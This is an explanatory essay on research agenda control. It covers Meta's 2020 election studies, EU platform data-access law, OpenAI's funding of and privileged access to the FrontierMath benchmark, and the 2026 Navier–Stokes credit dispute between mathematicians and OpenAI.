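The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises them:

- A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, led people to spend much less time on the platforms. On Facebook it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Polarisation, political knowledge and participation did not change significantly.
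- Removing reshared posts from Facebook reduced the amount of political news people saw. They also knew less about the news, but they were no less polarised.
- Reducing content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.
- A study of 208 million US users found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw rather different political news. Most sources of misinformation had conservative audiences.

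"Polarisation" here covers both disagreement on issues and affective polarisation, which means disliking people in the other party.

The three experiments lasted about three months, at the end of a bitter campaign. Wagner thought this was probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarisation, and that an ideal study would have begun almost two years before the vote, but the opportunity came only in the spring of 2020 and the team had to hurry. The volunteers were also unusual. Only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation to the reshares study took part, and people in its comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user.

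The experiments also changed a participant's feed without changing their friends' feeds. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a government made every feed chronological, which is what a government would want to know.

### Two readings of the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published the company's interpretation, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), on the day the papers appeared. He wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" do little to cause harmful polarisation or change political attitudes.

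The academics' summary had a different emphasis. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) began with the finding that algorithms are "extremely influential" in what people experience on the platforms. It then discussed the segregation of political news before adding that changing the algorithms had not swayed participants' attitudes.

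The journal *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the objection. He told Hendrix that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause of polarisation, so finding that it wasn't was no great discovery. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* called the claim a straw man. But Clegg also wrote that the questions were not fully settled, and he quoted the academics accurately on reshares. His statement was misleading mainly in the impression it would give a hurried reader. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* found that many headlines had repeated the company's interpretation.

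Under the safeguards, the academics controlled the papers but not Meta's publicity, though they had some influence over it. Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but it waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that five social scientists published a letter in *Science* in September 2024 criticizing the chronological feed experiment. The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm. However, Meta had introduced emergency "break glass" measures around the election to limit harmful content, so the algorithm differed somewhat from its usual form during those months.

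If the emergency changes had removed a lot of untrustworthy news from the usual feed, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in a normal year, and the algorithm would look better. The rise of more than two-thirds in untrustworthy content may therefore reflect the emergency changes as much as the chronological feed. The random assignment was still sound, but Meta controlled what the comparison group saw, and a reader who did not know about the changes could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Facebook today.

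### Precise answers to narrow questions

In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger (2024) calls the studies the pinnacle of social science research on social media. But he doubts that they taught us much and argues that they show the limits of this kind of research.

Munger's main objection is that platforms change too fast. Scientists usually find out whether a result applies elsewhere by repeating the study, but nobody can repeat this one because the circumstances that made the cooperation possible no longer exist and Facebook has changed since 2020. *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of Instagram, which moved heavily towards algorithmic recommendations after the experiment on its feed had ended, so by the time the results came out, people were worrying about a different feed from the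 one studied.

Munger also discusses the fifth paper, published in 2024, in which randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by an estimated 0.026 units on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046). This result was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.015), but not after a correction for the many outcomes the team had tested, since testing more outcomes produces more false positives. The corrected p-value was 0.076, above the threshold of 0.05 that the team had set in advance.

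The effect would be large enough to matter in a close election, but many readers will have remembered it as no effect. According to a summary of his paper, Munger thinks that applying such strict rules to an expensive study that nobody can repeat made null results, which suited Meta, more likely. That may be true, but the rules also protected the academics from accusations that they were hunting for a scandal. Without the rules, a project with hundreds of comparisons would have found some alarming effect by chance. A larger study would be a better response to a result like this one, but the academics had no power to order it.

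According to the same summary, the project reportedly cost Meta between $20 million and $25 million, which was roughly 0.019% of the company's revenue for 2023. Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms without waiting for academics to establish the platforms' effects, and should make the companies describe those effects themselves. He also asks whether the law should require experiments like these.

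More papers have appeared since. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied people who saw no political ads for six weeks before the vote. It came out in March 2026, more than five years after the election.

### Whether the academics should have refused

Meta maintains that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. Clegg pointed to the lack of a veto and noted that no technology company had opened itself to outside study of an election in this way before. Meta also had a serious reason to be careful with data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. People angered by that could not reasonably expect Meta to give every researcher a copy of its users' records.

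The academics argue that without Meta there would have been no study. Wagner agrees that in the spring of 2020 they could not have run these experiments or linked them to surveys on this scale in any other way. Some of the seventeen academics had long criticized Facebook, and Wagner thinks they joined partly to learn how to design better rules on access to data.

That was a good reason to take part in 2020, but a company can withdraw permission. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to produce it.

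### A legal right to data

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that access doesn't depend on a platform's permission. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, describe Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as the first law to entitle independent researchers to platform data in the public interest. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

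The article offers two routes, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, explains. For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply to the company. For data that only the company holds, they apply to a national regulator and must show that they:

1. belong to a research organisation
2. are independent of commercial interests
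3. have disclosed who funds the research
4. can keep the data secure and confidential
5. need these data, for this period, and are not asking for more than the research requires
6. will study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
7. will publish the results free of charge.

If the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. The European Commission enforces the duty to comply. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

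Under this law, Meta could not have picked its partners, paid for the study or decided which paper came first in the 2020 project. But the law also limits research questions to systemic risks. These cover a lot, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors, though a researcher who wants to know how people make friends online would have to frame the question in terms of a risk.

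### A request for TikTok's data

The first researchers to use the second route found it difficult. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request by two computer scientists and one legal scholar at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to know how paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that TikTok's research interface did not supply reliably, and for private material such as reported content and internal rules for moderators.

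They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application website opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven conditions. All of them worked full time at universities, but they had not proved that they were university researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also said too little about security, commercial independence, why they needed the data and how they would publish without exposing personal information.

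Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. They concluded that they had made the mistake of writing the application like a research grant proposal, when it was a legal request that somebody could challenge in court. They recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They do not blame the regulator, and they think access to such sensitive data should be hard to get.

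Strict conditions, however, are harder for small universities to meet, because they may have only a part-time lawyer where a large university has a legal department. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to pay for the long process of getting data. Those who have neither are often independent or early in their careers.

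### What the law had delivered by late 2026

By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications under the stronger of the two rights, which covers non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in mid-September, almost eleven months after the website opened, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any applications.

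The right to public data, in force since 2023, had achieved more, but unevenly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites reports of unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms also ask to see draft publications before release. In practice, companies still decide which accounts, formats and older posts count as public. To enforce data access, the Commission has fined X and accepted binding commitments from the online shop AliExpress.

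What happened with the network data could easily happen again under this law. Applicants must show that they need particular data, which is hard when they do not know what the company has. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found these superficial. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) proposes a minimum list of data that every platform would have to make available, explicitly including network data. Without such a list, researchers might still learn after publication that the right data had existed.

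The meaning of "data" is disputed. The law does not define the term, and according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), companies prefer to interpret it as ready-made sets of anonymous numbers. Such data suit economists better than anthropologists who want to read what people wrote. Wagner noticed that Meta, too, was more willing to share totals than to let researchers examine posts closely.

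Access to data also does not let researchers run experiments. Companies constantly test changes by showing different versions to different users, and researchers have asked for the results. Outsiders could learn from them what a company discovered about its own product, but they still could not test a feature the company did not want to build. Meta refused this kind of test in 2020.

The law now covers AI systems as well. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the new duties, according to Search Engine Journal, and these include giving vetted researchers access to data. The law's list of risks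 includes serious harm to mental well-being, so a psychologist who suspects that ChatGPT makes lonely people lonelier will be able to apply for the relevant records.

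## Mathematicians and the FrontierMath benchmark

The academics who worked with Meta knew who was paying for the study, and anyone could read their contract. In 2024 more than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI systems on hard mathematics. They dealt with Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and many didn't know that OpenAI was paying.

### How a benchmark sets questions

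AI developers make many small changes to a model and need to know which ones helped. Suppose a company tries two ways of training a model. The first raises its score on hard calculations from 20% to 26%. The second makes it better at showing students where a proof went wrong, which no benchmark measures. The company will probably keep the first and may never notice what the second did. As a result, nobody there will work on explaining proofs, even though the company never decided that it was unimportant.

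Scores also help companies attract attention and investment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* points out. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in 2026, gives the FrontierMath score in the first few sentences. So the people who write a popular benchmark can influence what developers at several companies work on without employing them.

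The format of the answers matters as much as the topics. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks it. This makes grading quick and leaves little room for argument. But mathematicians also write proofs, look for useful definitions and decide what is worth proving, and this kind of test doesn't measure that work.

It is hard to tell how much FrontierMath changed what companies did, because they were already working on mathematics and models might have improved just as fast without it.

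### What OpenAI bought

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical advice. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported a score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

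Until then, the public had not known of any connection. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing it publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch had asked for permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 presentation.

In January 2025, after one of its contractors complained online, Epoch AI explained the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

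Epoch also planned a holdout set of 50 problems, kept back to check whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the answers. OpenAI would own these problems and see the questions, but not the solutions. The set was still unfinished in January, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to check the o3 score in December. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

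Epoch later added a harder set of research-level problems, called Tier 4. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's access to the unpublished problems was as follows:

| Set | Problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

No other AI company had any of them.

### The promise about training

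OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that the company had not yet answered when asked whether it had used its access when training o3. The quoted words in the headline came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, who was describing how OpenAI had presented o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

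A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but outsiders would still have had trouble checking whether the company kept it, because they can't inspect its training data.

Later results give some indirect evidence about whether OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, its models should do better on those whose solutions it had. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of such problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had also done better on the held-out part of Tier 4, solving 10 of 20 problems there and 5 of the other 28, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The held-out problems may be easier, but these results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models were relying on memorised answers, at least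 in Tier 4. They don't establish what happened with o3, an earlier model.

They also can't detect whether a company is using the benchmark to guide development. A company could keep its promise about training and still run FrontierMath on every new version of a model, retaining whatever changes raised the score. Its models would then improve on the hidden problems as well as the visible ones. This wouldn't be cheating in the ordinary sense, and the resulting ability would be real. But it is the main way a benchmark directs research, and a company that owns the problems can do it as often as it likes, while a company without access has to wait for Epoch to run the test.

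### What the contributors had not known

The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential. According to the complaint The Decoder reported, most of them thought this meant only Epoch would use the problems, and many still had not heard of OpenAI's role after the o3 presentation.

The contract restricted public disclosure, but Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

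That is a poor safeguard, because people rarely ask about a sponsor they have no reason to suspect. The academics who worked with Meta had a similar problem with the network data. Mathematicians who would have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to do so. Others might have agreed but charged more, since people often accept less from a non-profit than from a large company. Nobody seems to have counted how many would have done either, and some contributors may not have minded.

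Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. Epoch adopted several rules in 2025:

- Contributors learn who is paying, and who will have access to the data, before they take part.
- Epoch names the funders when it releases a benchmark.
- Epoch keeps the ownership of future benchmarks.
- AI companies get access on equal terms, either because the benchmark is public or because any of them can pay for it.

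Tier 4 was already under way, and OpenAI paid for and owned it. But this time the website for the 2025 symposium, where mathematicians met to finish the problems, named OpenAI as the funder and described its access. Epoch still got its 50 problems, which suggests that it could have been open with contributors the first time too.

### Control over a problem and control over the test

Each contributor to FrontierMath chose the subject of a problem, wrote the problem and worked out the answer. This is more control than most domain experts in AI projects have had. A topologist, for example, could decide which idea in topology was worth testing, and a programmer was unlikely to overrule her.

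Epoch and OpenAI decided between themselves what the problem set as a whole was for, who owned it and who could use it. The mathematicians who contributed problems had no say in these decisions. A contributor who hoped to give the public early warning of dangerous abilities would have written the same kind of problem as a colleague who wanted AI to improve faster, and OpenAI could use both problems for its own purposes.

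The benchmark's purpose also affected its problems. Participants in the Tier 4 symposium each brought a problem based on a technique from their own research, then worked with colleagues to make it harder to solve with current AI strategies. The judges awarded a prize based partly on how long they expected a problem to remain unsolved by AI. A mathematician working without this goal might well prefer the version with the most elegant solution, even if a machine could find it.

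The contributors were also in a weak position to ask for better terms, because Epoch could replace any one mathematician who dropped out. The seventeen academics, by contrast, had bargained with Meta as a group, and the study could hardly have gone ahead without them.

### Is it normal for the client to own the work?

Epoch AI defended OpenAI's ownership as typical of commissioned work. This defense has considerable merit. A company that pays for a market survey normally owns it, and nobody expects the interviewers to decide how it is used. Hard problems are expensive because few people can write them, and Epoch had looked for other funders before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. It also kept the right to publish results for any model, including results that reflected badly on OpenAI.

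But the defence doesn't justify the secrecy, since OpenAI could have owned the benchmark and still told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that it did. Nor does it justify how OpenAI used the benchmark. Outsiders would have no reason to object if OpenAI had only tested its own models internally. But it published their scores next to those of rivals who had never seen the problems, and let readers assume that the benchmark was run independently. The economist Romer objected to this combination of secret payment and privileged access in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

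Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results. So the arrangement also hurt OpenAI, because a score that people doubt is less useful as publicity. Client ownership is a bad fit for a test that the public is supposed to trust, though it may be normal for a private one. Epoch's promise to own its later benchmarks suggests that it came to a similar view.

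### Benchmarks that Epoch owns

In January 2026 Epoch released a pilot called Open Problems, with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The charity Schmidt Sciences paid for it, and Epoch owns it. Contributors propose problems from their own research that they would like to see solved, and an editorial board of mathematicians reviews them. Epoch doesn't select problems for being difficult for AI.

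Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution, and any company can pay to use the verifiers. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, states that a buyer whose system solves a problem must tell the person who contributed it, and that the buyer, the contributor and Epoch share publication rights. Contributors can keep working on their problems in the meantime.

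Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was the only company that had bought access by the autumn of 2026. Its rivals could buy access on equal terms, which is an improvement, but none had done so yet.

The format also stayed much the same after the change of owner. The benchmark includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, such as "find a polynomial with these symmetries". Epoch admits that this favours concrete questions and may leave out theory-building. The pilot leaned towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch found the most suitable problems there.

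Epoch also has to decide who gets credit for solving a problem. In August 2026 it marked one problem, about a set of symmetries called the Mathieu group M23, as solved by humans, although the team had used AI. One team member said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", and changed the status of several problems.

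A mathematician had a larger role in the next edition. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose all of them and co-wrote the paper. He had earlier criticised people for treating his whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the problems were obscure or easy. He calls his selection very personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, one of his favourite topics.

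Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. This allows far more of mathematics than the verifiers do, but it still changes some questions. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A model can only prove or disprove a statement, so the benchmark replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

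The code and the budget are public, so other researchers can see what each model had to work with. Adamczewski and Bloom also say clearly that the benchmark measures how well models solve problems, not how well they find them. In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, several times larger than any single grant Epoch had in 2024. OpenAI remains a client, and in 2026 it paid for the verifiers and an audit of the FrontierMath data. But with that much money from elsewhere, Epoch can more easily refuse a contract that requires secrecy.

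### The scores in late 2026

The original benchmark is now almost too easy for the best AI models, and it also turned out to contain many mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338 of the 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's report on the model's results. Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's model of the time without Anthropic having access to the private problems, so exclusive access can't have been much of an advantage by then. GPT-6 Astra later reached 98% on Tier 4.

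The Erdős problems were much harder at first. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch made further attempts with the same model, raising the total to five solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, which few mathematics departments could spend on one experiment. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs of its own, which settled many of the remaining conjectures. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved.

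## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the mathematicians' response

The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath at least chose their own topics. In September 2026 OpenAI took up a line of research that two other mathematicians had chosen for themselves. The pair had been using OpenAI's software, among other tools, to work towards one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI solved it within a week of hearing a rumour about their progress.

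### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, to a fluid treated as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather.

The open question was whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach a state where its speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a blow-up. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against blow-up by evening out the motion. The related Euler equations describe an imaginary fluid with no viscosity, and researchers often work on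 both sets of equations.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. The official wording allows an outside force, such as a propeller stirring the fluid, but the force must be smooth. Otherwise a solver could make the fluid's speed infinite by applying an infinite force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method behind the solution to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After 2013, most specialists looked for blow-ups with computer simulations. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used methods that needed no computer, which made the pair unusual in the field. They build a solution out of infinitely many layers, each well behaved, that together make the fluid blow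 up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers made the outside force irregular, so the method did not meet the prize conditions.

### Eleven days

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration, independent of their employers. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August 2026 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and the two planned to spend more time making it readable.

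The dates below come from Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), in which an anonymous researcher summarises Buckmaster's public statement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI's staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and start their own attempt on all the open ones |
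| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that his work with Alpöge is a private collaboration |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer, then contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster announces the Euler result and publishes his statement |
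| 8 September | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result |

OpenAI used groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. It gave the groups different versions of each problem. Some groups had to prove that fluids always stay smooth, for example, while others had to find a blow-up. OpenAI also set them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blow-up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

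The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a second model took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check. OpenAI's staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

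### Allegations and replies

Both sides agree that OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing a rumour, but they disagree about whether it benefited from the pair's unpublished work and how its staff behaved.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the company. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. OpenAI's paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the agents may have found the method in that work, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did, rather than through the pair.

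Buckmaster also asked whether drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex could have reached the new model. He said he did not know and was not accusing anyone of using their data. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The Belgian Mathematical Society's commentator points out that a conversation with the user's name removed can still contain an original strategy or a whole sequence of steps in a proof.

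Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that by default OpenAI does not train on what its business customers type, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. These ordinary rules don't settle the question, because outsiders have to take the company's word that it follows them, as they did with its promise about FrontierMath.

Buckmaster says he received two proposals in conversations with Bubeck before the announcements. Under the first, Buckmaster and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would then publish its own. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge off the paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic.

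In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from authorship of Alpöge's own work. He did say that things would be simpler if Alpöge were not an Anthropic employee, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

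The two accounts differ, but both describe a Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge. Whether leaving him out was unfair depends partly on whose work the proof was. If it was entirely OpenAI's, the company could reasonably choose who wrote it up, although it would be odd to choose a professor who had not seen it. If it built on Alpöge's work, his employer's name was a bad reason to exclude him.

The most serious personal allegation is that Bubeck threatened Buckmaster. Buckmaster says that when he talked about going public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" and later said that he did not have to be nice. Bubeck called the accusations against him false and inflammatory. He said the call had turned hostile, and that he had faced "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He apologised for one remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him.

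The main public evidence about these conversations is the participants' accounts, which did not lead to an agreed version of events. In late October the Oxford mathematician András Juhász still referred to "alleged failures of attribution and confidentiality", though he said he was not excusing OpenAI's conduct. His essay, *AI and Mathematics* (2026), appeared on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians discuss AI.

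### When a supplier takes up its customers' question

Even if all these allegations are false, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a problem because a company whose tools they used heard that someone was close to a famous result, and it could put thousands of agents on the same question within days. Axios describes the issue as whether AI laboratories are competing with their own customers.

A rumour can help a competitor even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a researcher has five ideas for attacking a problem, and each would take a year to test. If she hears that someone has succeeded with the third, she can skip the other four. OpenAI says the rumour it heard was vaguer. It suggested only that Millennium problems had become solvable, and OpenAI tried all the open ones. The rumour was still useful, because a company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem if it thinks someone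 else's model has just solved it. Altman wrote that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved something major and was curious whether its own could too.

The Belgian commentator separates three possibilities. Using confidential drafts would be a serious breach. Hearing that a strategy was promising and then overtaking its inventors with more computing power would raise a question of fairness. Finding the method independently would be legitimate. The public evidence was not enough to establish which had happened. The second possibility matters most for research in general, because it breaks no obvious rule and a company could soon do it again.

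The difference in compute was large, and money alone would not have removed it, because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that found the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result but called this lack of access a major problem for open science and equal opportunity. Bubeck says he wanted to offer Buckmaster and Alpöge access to the model so they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to give internal technology to an Anthropic employee. If he had found a way, they would have worked on their own question with OpenAI's permission, much as the academics in the 2020 election study worked with Meta's permission.

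Because of Alpöge's employer, the dispute was not simply between two academics and a company. If Bubeck is right that the pair used internal Anthropic models, they had tools that most mathematicians lack. A professor with only a subscription to publicly available models would have been in a weaker position than either side.

AI companies are drawn to famous problems because outsiders recognise them. In *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026), the computer scientist Joshua Grochow says their sales pitch is that they have solved mathematics, the hardest thing people do, and can therefore solve everything. A question that only forty specialists understand is less useful for that pitch, however much it matters to them.

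Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working on their question to the end but lost control of when to publish. They released their papers before they had finished rewriting them, and Buckmaster apologised for one that he called "AI slop". Other mathematicians may now keep quiet about their progress or avoid problems that a company might want to solve. Either habit would change what people work on or whom they work with, even if no one at a company decided that it should.

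### Credit for the earlier work

Both proofs relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society also named Fan Zheng among those whose strategy OpenAI's proof closely followed.

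OpenAI cited the earlier papers, recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first with their Euler result, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. But its paper listed only "OpenAI" as the author. The Belgian Mathematical Society's commentator objected that this hides who chose the problem, who guided the agents and who picked out their useful results.

The European Mathematical Society was less critical. It noted the paper's acknowledgment that mathematicians and AI models worked on the result together, and said that questions about authorship and credit for such work still need to be answered.

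Credit affects which questions researchers study next because universities and funders use it to decide whom to support. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years on an approach that few others were following. A funder who believes that a machine solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours may see no reason to pay for other mathematicians to pursue unpopular ideas, and future machines would then have less human work to build on.

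### The Fields medallists' letter

Some mathematicians had worried about losing control of their field before the Navier–Stokes dispute. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from the IMA, a British professional body, summarises the Leiden Declaration of June 2026. One of the dangers it lists is that mathematicians could lose the freedom to set their own research agenda if commercial interests, or simply what the technology can do, begin to shape research.

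On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it and invited others to sign. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They warn that AI companies could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas by producing true-or-false answers faster and faster. Of the five decisions, they object mainly to the measure of success. They want it to be what people have come to understand rather than the companies' count of famous problems solved.

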